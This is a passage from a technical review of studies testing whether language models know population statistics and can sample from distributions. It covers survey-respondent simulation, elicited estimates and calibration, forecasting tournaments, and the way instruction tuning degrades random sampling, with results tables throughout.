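| Model's answers (true rates 10%, 20%, 30%) | Score from 0 to 100 | Accuracy | Adaptability | Structure | Population Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 20%, 20% | 67 | 0.93 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| 20%, 40%, 60% | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 30%, 20%, 10% | 33 | 0.87 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |

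The last row shows a weakness of the newer method. A model that puts the groups in exactly the reverse order gets the highest Population Fidelity score, because reversing the order doesn't change the distances between groups.

The real models failed for a simpler reason. Their answers were mostly close to the survey's average, and the differences they did produce between groups had little to do with the real differences. Across 164 combinations of model, question and way of asking, median accuracy was 0.83 and median structure was only 0.06. Giving every group the survey's average answer has an accuracy of 0.85 to 0.92, depending on the question, and it matched or beat the models in 157 combinations.

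More variation did not help much. Excluding the fine-tuned models and the older Mixtral model, which da Silva and colleagues used to reproduce an earlier study, differences between groups were too small in 43 of 52 cases and too large in the other nine. Only one of those nine had a structure above 0.1. The models included Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, so the problem is not confined to models from 2024 and 2025.

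The low structure score may partly reflect noise in the survey. The survey estimates a group's distribution imprecisely when the group has few respondents, which adds noise to every distance between that group and another. Randomly splitting each group's respondents in half and comparing the halves would show how high a score is possible with these data.

da Silva and colleagues also fine-tuned six of the models on German or Mexican answers to other questions from the survey. Mexican training moved the models' average answers about 0.04 closer to the Mexican average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their Population Fidelity within Mexico nevertheless fell slightly, by 0.01 on average. German training lowered it within Germany by 0.02. A researcher who had checked only the national average would have counted the Mexican training as a success.

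These questions are mostly about attitudes, which may be harder to learn from text than facts about people's lives. Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, found such a difference in two American surveys. They gave models eight of a real respondent's answers, with or without details such as age, religion and education, and had them predict the person's other answers. They tested eleven open models on both surveys, and GPT-4.1, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5 on one. Overall, the models' predictions made groups look too similar. The predictions preserved differences in circumstances such as savings and debts, but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes to government and inequality. Larger models made these errors too.

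Wang and colleagues also gave models one person's earlier answers together with another person's demographic details. The differences between groups then mostly followed the details in the prompt rather than the real group of the person who had given the answers. This shows that the models associate labels such as "Catholic" or "graduate" with particular answers, and that these associations can outweigh the evidence from the individual's own answers. A model can therefore reproduce a known difference between two groups from the label alone.

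### Surveys written from memory

The results for two American states look better at first. In *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis*, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 6,220 survey records for Colorado and 3,044 for Mississippi, in batches of 75. Each record had 14 variables from the 2023 telephone health survey. The prompt named the survey and asked for realistic distributions, but gave no figures.

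The researchers measured the mismatch for each variable by the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which averages the Kullback–Leibler divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The average over the 14 variables was between 0.022 and 0.046:

| Variable | Colorado, GPT-4.1 | Colorado, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mississippi, GPT-4.1 | Mississippi, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
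|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Exercise | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.016 | 0.002 |
| General health | 0.012 | 0.024 | 0.021 | 0.007 |
| Diabetes | 0.061 | 0.046 | 0.053 | 0.057 |
| Income | 0.014 | 0.025 | 0.102 | 0.037 |
| Health insurance | 0.086 | 0.130 | 0.178 | 0.121 |
| Average of all 14 | 0.022 | 0.026 | 0.046 | 0.031 |

A small divergence can correspond to a fairly large error. If half of a state's people exercise but 67% of the people in a model's records do, the divergence is only 0.022. If 10% have a certain disease but no one in the records does, the divergence is 0.052, about the same as the figures for diabetes. Converted to total variation distance, the averages in the last row are consistent with up to 17% of a typical variable's entries being in the wrong category in the best case and up to 25% in the worst.

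Health insurance was the hardest variable. Gemini gave too many people insurance through their employers, while GPT-4.1 put too many on Medicaid and generated no uninsured people. GPT-4.1's result is equivalent to always answering 100% when asked how likely someone is to be insured, which would score 0 on the benchmark of Plečko and colleagues.

The models captured several differences between the states. Colorado's real population is healthier and exercises more than Mississippi's, and the models' records showed both differences, though they slightly exaggerated the one in general health. This is evidence of conditional knowledge, because a model that had learned only national averages would have described the same kinds of people in both states.

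A second test measured how well the models captured relations between variables. The researchers reweighted the models' records for each neighbourhood until their totals for age, sex, race, income and education matched census data. This adjustment did not use the health variables, so a neighbourhood's estimated health depended on how the models had related health to the other characteristics. For the share of people in fair or poor health, the neighbourhood estimates correlated with CDC estimates at 0.74 to 0.87, compared with 0.83 in both states for real survey records. For insurance, the correlations were between −0.08 and 0.26, compared with 0.59 and 0.48 for real records.

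The health result suggests that the models had learned which kinds of people tend to be in poor health. It does not show that they had learned how large the differences are, because correlations don't measure errors in the overall level, and in Colorado both models overestimated people's health. The CDC also used a statistical model to estimate its figures from the same telephone survey, which makes the neighbourhood pattern easier to reproduce. The language models may have recalled published results instead of inferring anything from other text, since the prompt included an instruction to use what they knew about this well-known survey.

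Some artificial populations match official figures much more closely without relying on a language model's knowledge of them. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, examined one million invented South Koreans that the chipmaker Nvidia released in April 2026. The distribution of these invented people by sex, age group and province had a total variation distance of only 0.018 from that month's population register. But a separate statistical model, built on official data, had assigned these characteristics, and a language model only wrote the accompanying descriptions, so the close match is not evidence of what the language model had learned.

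Song and Hong also found that the distance depended on which official figures they used. It fell to 0.0056 when they used the 2024 census of Korean nationals, which leaves out citizens living abroad. The register also changed between January 2025 and April 2026, by more than twice the smallest distance they had found between it and the invented people. These differences are tiny compared with the errors of the models that wrote the American records. But if a model came within one or two points of the official figures, whether it appeared to match them could depend on the date and definition of those figures.

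## Stated estimates, and how many observations they are worth

Scores on the population benchmarks depended heavily on the baseline, and a score of 41 out of 100 is hard to interpret in practical terms. Researchers can also measure an estimate's accuracy by the number of real observations needed to match it. If a model's estimate of the diabetes rate is about as accurate as one from testing 50 randomly chosen adults, it is worth 50 observations.

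The average of n random observations typically misses the true average by σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the individual values. An estimate that misses by e is therefore worth

n = σ² / e²

observations. For a yes-or-no characteristic that a share p of people have, σ² is p(1 − p). For the 15.8% of American adults with diabetes, that is 0.133. An estimate that is 5 percentage points off is then worth 53 observations, and one that is 10 points off is worth 13. A model that answered 0%, as if nobody had diabetes, would still be worth about five.

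An estimate worth five observations can therefore be very poor. If individuals differ more, an estimate with the same error is worth more observations, because a small sample is less reliable.

### Averages that are unlikely to be in print

*OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) compared models' estimates of 178 statistics with estimates from small samples. Of these statistics, 43 came from job postings on Glassdoor, 61 from PitchBook (a database of companies and their funding), and 74 from NHANES (the examination survey that supplied the diabetes rates).

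To avoid testing recall, a program built most of the questions at random. It picked up to three conditions, kept only the rows of data that met them, and computed an average for that group. One example is the average weight of American adults who have diabetes and whose blood mercury lies within a certain range. The program discarded groups that were too small and required each condition to shift the average by at least 5%. The average weight of all American adults is easy to find in print, but the average for such a group probably isn't. (Nineteen of the statistics are overall averages with no conditions.)

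The models had to state a distribution for each statistic by choosing a type of curve and setting its parameters. This distribution expresses uncertainty about the group's average, whereas iterated prompting is meant to recover how the group's members differ. For example, a doctor may be sure that a group's average weight is between 85 and 95 kg even though individual patients weigh anything from 50 to 150 kg.

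For comparison, Renda and colleagues estimated each group's average from five randomly drawn members, starting from a flat prior. The *error ratio* is the model's average error divided by that of these sample estimates, so a ratio below 1 means the model's error is smaller. The *win rate* is the share of statistics for which the model's estimate is closer to the truth than the sample estimates are on average.

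The table gives win rates for OpenAI's o4-mini, released in April 2025. "Alone" compares the model's estimate with the sample. "Combined" compares the model's distribution with the flat prior after both are updated with the same sample.

| Observations | Glassdoor, alone | Glassdoor, combined | PitchBook, alone | PitchBook, combined | NHANES, alone | NHANES, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
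| 5 | 37% | 71% | 51% | 70% | 74% | 70% |
| 10 | 22% | 69% | 51% | 77% | 60% | 65% |
| 20 | 13% | 68% | 49% | 80% | 47% | 57% |
| 30 | 9% | 71% | 51% | 82% | 38% | 50% |

Renda and colleagues summarise the models' estimates as worth about five observations, but the number varies widely between datasets. Measured by win rate, o4-mini's estimates were worth fewer than five observations on Glassdoor and between 10 and 20 on NHANES.

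On PitchBook, o4-mini beat the sample about half the time, however large the sample was. A likely reason is that company funding is extremely uneven. Suppose 99 companies have raised $1 million each and one has raised $1 billion, so the average is about $11 million. A random sample of 30 will miss the billion-dollar company seven times in ten and have an average of $1 million. A model that guessed $5 million would usually be closer to the true average without knowing much about the companies.

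The error ratios were less favourable than the win rates. Most models had average errors no smaller than those from five observations, and some did significantly worse. The units may explain part of the difference. Renda and colleagues average the errors over all of a domain's statistics before dividing, so an error of 10 in average cholesterol counts far more than an error of 0.1 in the share of people with a disease.

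o4-mini could win on NHANES without knowing anything about the particular group. Suppose adults weigh 82 kg on average, with a standard deviation of 20 kg, and a group's average is 5% higher. The overall average would be off by about 4 kg for this group, which makes it worth 24 observations. Renda and colleagues compared the models only with samples, so we can't tell how often the overall average would have won, though it was hard to beat on the population benchmarks.

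### Why a weak estimate still helps

In the "combined" columns, o4-mini's distribution improved on the flat prior in most cases, even on Glassdoor, where its estimates alone were poor. An invented example shows how this can happen. A group's true average weight is 90 kg, and individual weights have a standard deviation σ of 20 kg. A model states a bell curve centred on m = 82 kg with a standard deviation τ of 9 kg. Five members of the group happen to weigh 97 kg on average. Bayes' rule combines the two as

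combined estimate = (n₀ × m + n × x̄) / (n₀ + n), with n₀ = σ² / τ²

where n is the number of observations and x̄ is their average. Here n₀ is 400/81, or about 5, so the model's estimate and the sample get equal weight and the combined estimate is 89.5 kg. The model was 8 kg too low and the sample 7 kg too high, and the errors nearly cancel.

If the errors in the two estimates are independent and about equally large, averaging the estimates reduces the typical error by about 30%, as much as doubling the sample would, even though the errors do not always point in opposite directions. The model's estimate has less weight when there is more data. If 30 people averaged 92 kg, the combined estimate would be 90.6 kg.

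The number n₀ is how many observations the model's estimate counts as, given the standard deviation the model states. If it had stated a standard deviation of 3 kg instead of 9 kg, n₀ would be 44, and combining its estimate with the data from the five people would give 83.5 kg. The centre of the model's distribution would be the same, but its overconfidence would give the data too little weight.

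Renda and colleagues therefore also scored the whole distribution, using the *continuous ranked probability score*:

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx

F(x) is the probability the model gives to values up to x, and y is the true value. The term 1(x ≥ y) is 0 when x is below y and 1 otherwise. Lower scores are better. If the model in the example had put all its probability on 82 kg, its score would equal its error, 8. The score penalises both false precision and vagueness. It is 6.3 with a standard deviation of 3 kg, 4.8 with 9 kg, and 7.9 with 30 kg.

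By this measure, the five-observation baseline did about as well as the models or better. The ratio of o4-mini's score to the baseline's was 1.01 on PitchBook, 1.17 on NHANES and 2.42 on Glassdoor, where a ratio above 1 means the model did worse. For GPT-4o, the ratios were 1.10, 1.86 and 3.31. The only ratio below 1 was o3-mini's 0.99 on PitchBook.

All the models tended to overestimate. Their distributions were generally too narrow on PitchBook and NHANES and too wide on Glassdoor. On PitchBook, even the best models needed three standard deviations on either side of their estimates to cover 80% of the true values, compared with 1.3 for a well-calibrated normal distribution. Changing the system prompt, the amount of reasoning or the way of asking for the distribution made little difference for GPT-4o or o4-mini.

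### December weather in 25 cities

In an earlier test, Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024), in *Had enough of experts?*, asked language models for the distribution of daily temperature and rainfall in December in 25 large and small cities around the world. The models in their experiments on stated distributions included GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. The researchers counted how many days of real weather records a simple statistical model needed before it predicted other December days better than the language model did.

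If December temperatures in a city have a standard deviation of 4°C, an estimate that is 1°C off is worth 16 days of data, and one that is 4°C off is worth a single day. In many cases, the language models' estimates matched the records less closely than estimates from two days of data, the minimum for the comparison. The models did slightly better on larger cities, which people write about more, but not clearly better on cities in English-speaking countries.

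Selby and colleagues also measured how much data the models' estimates implied. For 25 invented questions about proportions, the models gave beta distributions, which have two parameters, α and β. Their sum can be read as the number of observations behind the estimate. For example, α = 2 and β = 8 carry about as much weight as observing ten people, two of whom have the characteristic. GPT models consistently gave larger sums than Llama models, and Mistral 7B occasionally gave an α of 1,000 or more. The differences between models were larger than those between subjects, so a confident distribution may reflect a model's general tendencies more than its knowledge of the subject.

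### Larger models, longer reasoning and wider intervals

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, tested eleven models, most of them from late 2025. They asked 400 questions, 100 each about personality traits, American health, health in different countries and the labour market. Like Renda and colleagues, they computed the answers from raw data instead of taking them from publications. Each model had to give an estimate and a 95% interval, which should contain the true value 95 times in 100.

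The table gives the median error as a percentage of the true value at low and high reasoning effort:

| Model | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71% | 37% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 82% |
| GPT-5 nano | 89% | 78% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% | 91% |

Hobor and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more accurate and that extra reasoning brings no consistent benefit. Gemini 3 Pro's apparent decline with more reasoning is probably an artefact, because at low effort it gave no usable answer to 21.5% of the questions, and those it did answer tended to be easier.

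OpenAI's three models are an exception to the pooled result. All three made smaller errors at high effort, although they also answered more of the questions. Reasoning may help only some models recall and combine related facts.

The intervals were far too narrow. Depending on the model and the effort, they contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time. The wording may explain some of this, since the example question that Hobor and colleagues print asks for a "95% confidence interval", a term also used for the margin of error that surveys publish. That margin covers only random sampling error. A model that gave a typical survey margin would look very overconfident even if its uncertainty about the estimate was much larger. Renda and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by explaining what kind of uncertainty they meant.

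Hobor and colleagues then corrected the intervals with *conformal prediction*. They set aside 30% of the questions and, for each one, divided the estimate's error by the width of the stated interval. They chose a value q so that about 95% of these ratios were at most q. For the remaining questions, the new interval was the estimate plus or minus q times the old width. Coverage rose to nearly 95% for most combinations of model, effort and subject.

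The corrected intervals are very wide. Hobor and colleagues typically found a q between 2 and 5 and describe this as widening the intervals by the same factor. Their formula, however, makes the intervals 4 to 10 times as wide, because it extends them by q times the old width on each side of the estimate. With q = 2, an estimate of 15% with an interval from 10% to 20% becomes 15% with an interval from −5% to 35%. The correction makes the stated confidence accurate but adds no knowledge about the quantity.

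The models' answers to percentage questions about American health had a median of 18.0%, against a true median of 40.3%. Hobor and colleagues suggest that models default to low figures when unsure. They also report that models came closer to the truth than a fixed answer of 50% in 97.5% of cases where the true figure was below 20%, but in only 57.8% where it was above 50%. Much of that difference comes from the comparison itself. If the true figure is 10%, any answer below 50% is closer than the fixed answer, but if it is 60%, only answers between 50% and 70% are. The gap between the two medians is better evidence that models guess low.

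In a small trial, Hobor and colleagues let some of the models search the web, and the results got worse overall. The median error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2's error fell by about half, but on only 32 questions, too few to rule out chance. A search for a statistic that nobody has published will mostly find figures for other groups, years or definitions, which could make a reasonable estimate less accurate.

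### Does a model use the distribution it states?

A language model can state one expectation and act on another. Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025), in *AutoElicit*, found signs of this while trying to predict urinary tract infections in people with dementia from sensors in their homes. They used a linear model, which predicts from a weighted sum of features such as the number of bathroom visits. Because they had few confirmed cases, they asked language models to estimate how large each weight should be and how uncertain each estimate was. They worded each request 100 ways and merged the answers into one distribution per weight.

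With the stated distributions as its prior, the linear model reached the same peak accuracy 220 days earlier in the study than with a prior that contained no medical knowledge. The data were private, so the language models could not have memorised them. But the models may still have learned from medical texts which signs go with an infection, and correctly making each weight positive or negative could account for much of the gain.

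Capstick and colleagues then examined which weights GPT-3.5 Turbo used when it made predictions itself. They described the task, told it to behave like a linear model, and gave it made-up feature values but no real cases. They worked out the weights that would have produced its predictions. Repeating this many times gave a distribution of these weights, which they compared with the distribution the model had stated. They measured the difference with the *energy statistic*, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1.

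| Task | Difference between stated weights and weights at work |
|---|---|
| Urinary tract infection | 0.39 |
| Progression of diabetes | 0.38 |
| Breast cancer | 0.31 |
| Heart disease | 0.18 |
| Underactive thyroid | 0.15 |

The weights GPT-3.5 Turbo used in its predictions often clustered around zero, as if it had almost no prior information about the features. Capstick and colleagues suspect that the model had learned the relevant information but could not apply it while predicting. This is plausible because the task also required arithmetic with many features at once. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, and the gap may be a different size in newer ones.

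Capstick and colleagues also gave the model real cases and checked whether it revised its weights as Bayes' rule requires. Only two tasks allowed a clear comparison, and the model followed the rule for diabetes but not for heart disease. This weakens the case for iterated prompting, whose proof assumes that the responder follows Bayes' rule.

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities that newer models stated with the decisions they made. In one conversation, they described a patient and asked the model for the probability of a disease. In another, they described the same patient and asked the model to diagnose the disease, rule it out or decline to decide. The patients came from CDC survey data on diabetes, heart records, and two statistical models built by a paediatrician, one of children with fever and one of crying babies.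 The language models were GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

Suppose a model gives each patient in two groups a 30% chance of diabetes, but diagnoses it in one group and rules it out in the other. If diabetes is more common in the diagnosed group, the decisions must reflect information that the stated 30% left out. In general, if a model's decisions help predict who is ill even when its stated probability is already known, that probability leaves out some of the information the model used.

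In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decisions carried extra information, though for most models the amount was small. Adding the decision reduced prediction error by 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout, and by 5% to 6% for DeepSeek R1 and both versions of GPT-5. On the diabetes data, the reduction was about 30% for Llama 4 Scout and less than 1% for the others.

The near-zero results for diabetes could also occur if a model made the same decision for nearly every patient, because a constant decision carries no information. They therefore need not mean that the stated probabilities were complete. Another test fits this explanation. As the stated probability rises, a coherent decision maker should move steadily towards actions that make sense if the patient is ill. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly passed this test, but none of them involved diabetes.

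Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models' probabilities were consistent with each other. If half of a group are men and a model estimates the risk at 30% for men and 20% for women, it should estimate 25% for the whole group. The models' answers usually deviated from this rule by much more than the predictions of an ordinary statistical program did, so no single distribution could have produced both their marginal and conditional estimates.

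These tests measure consistency rather than accuracy, so a model could pass all of them while acting on a diabetes rate twice the real one. The results do support using the stronger models' stated probabilities as a rough guide to the expectations behind their decisions.

### Forecasts of real events

Entrants in forecasting tournaments give the same kind of answer, a probability or a distribution, about events that have not happened yet, so training text cannot contain the outcomes. The forecasting platform Metaculus has run such tournaments for AI systems, or bots, since 2024 and compares the best bots with professional forecasters.

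*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The gap had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. If the teams were equally good, a difference of at least 0.26 would arise by chance about 93% of the time, so the result is a statistical tie. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from a separate benchmark.

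These systems have more to work with than a bare model does. According to its maker, the bot that won in spring 2026 ran several news and web searches in parallel, checked the web pages that would settle each question, and combined the forecasts from repeated runs. Metaculus also entered its own simpler bots, but even these gave the model a summary of recent news, along with background, the exact rules for settling the question and the current date, all in one prompt. The prompt also included instructions to consider how much time was left and what would happen if nothing changed. The more elaborate systems did better than these bots, the best of which used GPT-5.1 and was the only one to reach the top 20 of 173.

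Combining forecasts helps because errors that differ between forecasts partly cancel. In spring, the best bot alone was 4.51 points behind the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots were about 2 points behind. Adding weaker bots removed the benefit. In summer, a team of all 274 bots was 12.08 points behind the professionals.

Some bots also correct for overconfidence by keeping their forecasts within fixed limits, such as 5% and 95%. Metaculus (2026) reports that among the winning bots of autumn 2025, this practice had the strongest correlation with a better score, at 0.48. Such correlations are only suggestive. In the spring survey of bot makers, Metaculus compared 33 features across about 42 bots and warned that such a small sample supports few conclusions.

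Web search made estimates worse in the trial by Hobor and colleagues, yet successful forecasting bots rely on it. The kind of question could explain the difference. One typical tournament question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026, which reporters and analysts write about constantly. Few people write about quantities like those in the trial, such as the share of a narrow group of Americans with a certain health problem, so a model has to estimate them from what it knows about similar groups.

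## Models that can describe a distribution but not sample from it

A forecaster only has to state a probability, but in many of the earlier experiments, researchers asked a model for one patient or one answer, repeated the request hundreds of times and counted the results. These counts show what probabilities the model has learned only if its answers vary in the same proportions.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for a random whole number from 1 to 100 in 200 separate requests. It answered 42 in 78% of them. When they ruled out 42, 52% of its answers were 37. When they asked for a number from 1 to 10, 97% of its answers were 7.

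GPT-4o did no better when the researchers told it what proportions to aim for. It picked a probable answer and gave it every time. When they asked for A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%, it answered A all 200 times, and when they swapped the percentages, it answered B all 200 times. Another prompt called for 1 half the time, 5 half the time, and never 2, 3 or 4. GPT-4o avoided the forbidden numbers but always answered 1.

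### One answer at a time or all at once

Jang and colleagues then compared ways of asking GPT-4o for the same five distributions, including a fair coin and an uneven choice among five options. These are some of the results:

| Request | Average total variation distance from the target |
|---|---|
| One answer | 0.52 |
| One answer, after 20 examples in the right proportions | 0.50 |
| One answer, after picking a random number and applying a rule | 0.48 |
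| One answer, after step-by-step instructions | 0.43 |
| A list of 20 answers | 0.03 |
| The probability of each answer | 0.03 |

The last figure is as good as it could be. The researchers had an ordinary program draw 200 answers from the probabilities GPT-4o stated, and even if those probabilities were perfect, the draws would differ from the target distribution by about 0.04 on average because of chance. But the prompt gave GPT-4o the distribution, so the model only had to repeat it. This experiment isolates the ability to sample and does not test what the model knows about the world.

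GPT-4o's lists were not random samples either. The 20 answers came in nearly the same order each time, and for the coin the model mostly alternated between heads and tails. It could use the answers already in the list to work out which ones were missing. When the researchers asked for a "list" of one answer, the model was as bad at sampling as when they asked for a single answer without mentioning a list.

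In the random-number method, GPT-4o had to choose a number between 0 and 1, then answer A if it was below 0.7 and B otherwise. The method failed because the numbers it chose ran from 0.23 to 0.65, so the answer was always A. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, supplied the random number themselves. Qwen3 models with at least 8 billion parameters, which could not produce the random number on their own, then turned it into draws that passed statistical tests, both for ten equally likely digits and for a bell curve.

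### Why a higher temperature does not help

Before choosing a token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a *logit*. For two answers with logits z_A and z_B, the ratio of their probabilities is

p(A) / p(B) = exp[(z_A − z_B) / T]

where T is the temperature. Choosing A 70% of the time requires a ratio of 70 to 30, or 2.33. The logarithm of 2.33 is 0.85, so at the usual temperature of 1 the logits should differ by 0.85.

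GPT-4o's logits for A and B differed by more than 14. A gap of 14 makes A about 1.2 million times as probable as B, so 200 answers will almost certainly all be A. The gap was only 6.5 when the prompt did not mention the percentages. Stating them widened it, apparently because GPT-4o treated "70%" as support for answering A.

Raising the temperature shrinks the gap between A and B, but a ratio of 70 to 30 would need a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI allows at most 2. At 2, A is still about 1,100 times as probable as B. Removing the limit would not solve the problem, because a high temperature also raises the probability of every other token. At 17, a token whose logit is 50 below A's would be about 5% as probable as A, and there are thousands of such tokens, so the model would rarely output either answer.

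The temperature required also differs between targets. For GPT-4o, it was about 7 for a choice among three answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and at least 56 for one of the choices among five answers. Gu and colleagues tried temperatures up to 10 without getting accurate samples, and the highest settings produced many malformed answers.

### The effect of instruction training

Next-word training rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its text. Training that rewards single answers instead pushes the model towards always giving the answer with the highest reward, even when the difference is small. If answer A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0.9, a model that gives A 70% of the time and B 30% averages 0.97, while one that always gives A averages 1. Developers usually limit this effect by adding a penalty for moving too far from the model as it was before this training.

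Jang and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on the same five distributions:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

All three base models also missed both uneven five-way targets by at least 0.30. Tuning did not always make sampling worse, since Llama's error on the 70/30 choice fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Reward-based training cannot fully explain the harm from tuning, because Mistral's developers describe its tuning as training on example answers only.

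The error grew with each later stage of training in the OLMo-2 models, whose developers released a version from each stage. The average distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after training on example answers, 0.411 after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Additional training did not have this effect on Qwen2.5-Coder, which started from the Qwen base model and trained on trillions more tokens without instructions. Its distance was 0.168.

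These comparisons have a weakness. The base models saw three worked examples before each question, because they often do not follow bare instructions, and the tuned models saw none. Another experiment avoids this by using the same prompt throughout and changing only the parameters θ:

θ = θ_base + α (θ_tuned − θ_base)

With α = 0 this is the base model, with α = 1 it is the tuned model, and with α = 1.25 it goes a quarter further in the same direction. The average distances were:

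| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, tuned on example answers | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

This is strong evidence that tuning causes much of the failure in these two models. Gu and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked models for a random digit. The reasoning version of OLMo 3 7B gave the digit 3 a probability of 69%, while the base model gave each digit between 6% and 14%. West and Potts (2025) found in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* that base models also did better at games such as rock-paper-scissors, where a predictable player loses.

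### More recent models

Jang and colleagues repeated some of their tests on five other tuned models. The last column is the average distance for the five distributions when the model gave one answer at a time:

| Model | Favourite number from 1 to 100 | Share of answers | Distance when sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 0.47 |
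| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 0.29 |

When asked for lists of 20 answers, all of these models came within 0.05 of every target. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, was the best sampler of the six, but it missed by more than most of the small base models did.

Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *UNPREDICTABENCH*, built a larger test with 448 problems. Some name a distribution and its parameters. Others give a short program or a situation, such as an inspector who checks six components with stated chances of failure, and ask for one possible result. The researchers put each problem to a model 100 times and compared its answers with 10,000 draws from the correct distribution. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

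D = max over x of |F_model(x) − F_true(x)|

F(x) is the share of values that are at most x, so D is the largest gap between the two cumulative curves. A model fails a problem if a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. The score, called KS@100, is the percentage of problems the model passes.

With 100 answers, this rule allows a gap of up to about 0.22, which is lenient. In the inspector's problem, the probability of no failures is about 76%. A model that always answered 0 would have a gap of 0.24 and narrowly fail, but one that answered 0 95% of the time and 1 the rest of the time would pass.

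Even so, the best model, Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Super 120B, passed only 32.64% of the problems. GPT-4o passed 23.90%, GPT-5.4 15.18% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 4.70%, all without reasoning before they answered. Qwen3.5 2B, a small model with 2 billion parameters, passed 17.67%, so general ability is a poor guide to this skill. A model can also fail because it has not worked out the distribution from the program or the situation, but much of Nemotron's difficulty was with sampling. On the problems with text or code, asking it for ten answers at a time raised its score from about 35% to 52%, while letting it reason first added only one point.

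The paper's figures show that three small models scored lower on the text and code problems after instruction tuning. Llama 3.2 1B, for example, fell from 11.3% to 2.8%. The paper's text instead says that tuning slightly raised the three models' scores, which would contradict Jang and colleagues.

### Models in the role of survey respondents

The failure matters for a popular method in social science. A researcher describes a person to the model, has it answer a survey question as that person would, and pools the answers from many such invented people. Jang and colleagues tried the method with GPT-4o on 100 Pew Research Center survey questions, each with five ordered answer options. They used 100 invented people, described by race, sex, age, education, income and party.

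The pooled answers differed from the Pew results by an average total variation distance of 0.46. When the researchers instead asked GPT-4o once, without a role, what percentage of people would choose each answer, the distance was 0.22.

Each invented person represents many real people, who would not all answer alike. Suppose 60% of every such group agree with a statement. If the model always gives the more common answer, the pooled result is 100% agreement, even if the model could have stated the correct 60%. GPT-4o's answers varied little. When the researchers tested 100 combinations of person and question 50 times each, the answer never changed in 57 of them.

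Copying the traits of the actual respondents to each question still gave a distance of 0.48, so a poor choice of people to role-play was not the problem. Role-play was also less accurate than description where GPT-4o knew little. On the 25 questions it described worst, its pooled answers had a distance of 0.49, compared with 0.34 for its descriptions.

A distance of 0.22 is still large, since it means 22% of the answers are in the wrong category. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) reports distances for similar questions about opinions and taste in books. Dividing the answers evenly was off by 0.36. On the questions that people also tried, GPT-4's stated percentages were off by 0.20 and the people's guesses by 0.25. So a good description beats an even split but is only slightly better than an ordinary person's guess. GPT-4o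 may also have recalled some of Pew's results, since Pew publishes them.

Meister and colleagues also read GPT-4's probabilities for the answer letters directly. These were off by 0.55, much worse than an even split would have been. GPT-4 had put nearly all its probability on one or two letters. Many researchers treat such probabilities as the most faithful record of a model's expectations.

For studies that need an answer from each invented person, Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the person's description in the prompt, which reduced the distance from 0.46 to 0.36. Any added variety would help a model that keeps repeating itself, but this variety was partly realistic, because the model's differences between Democrats and Republicans also correlated more closely with the real ones (0.68, up from 0.57). *Data-Driven Personas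 for Survey Simulation* (2026) has each invented person state a distribution instead of one answer.

### Training models to sample

A researcher can get the probabilities from a model and use an ordinary program to draw random samples from them. This works for survey answers but not for patient stories, because nobody can list every possible story. Several groups have therefore tried to improve the models' own sampling.

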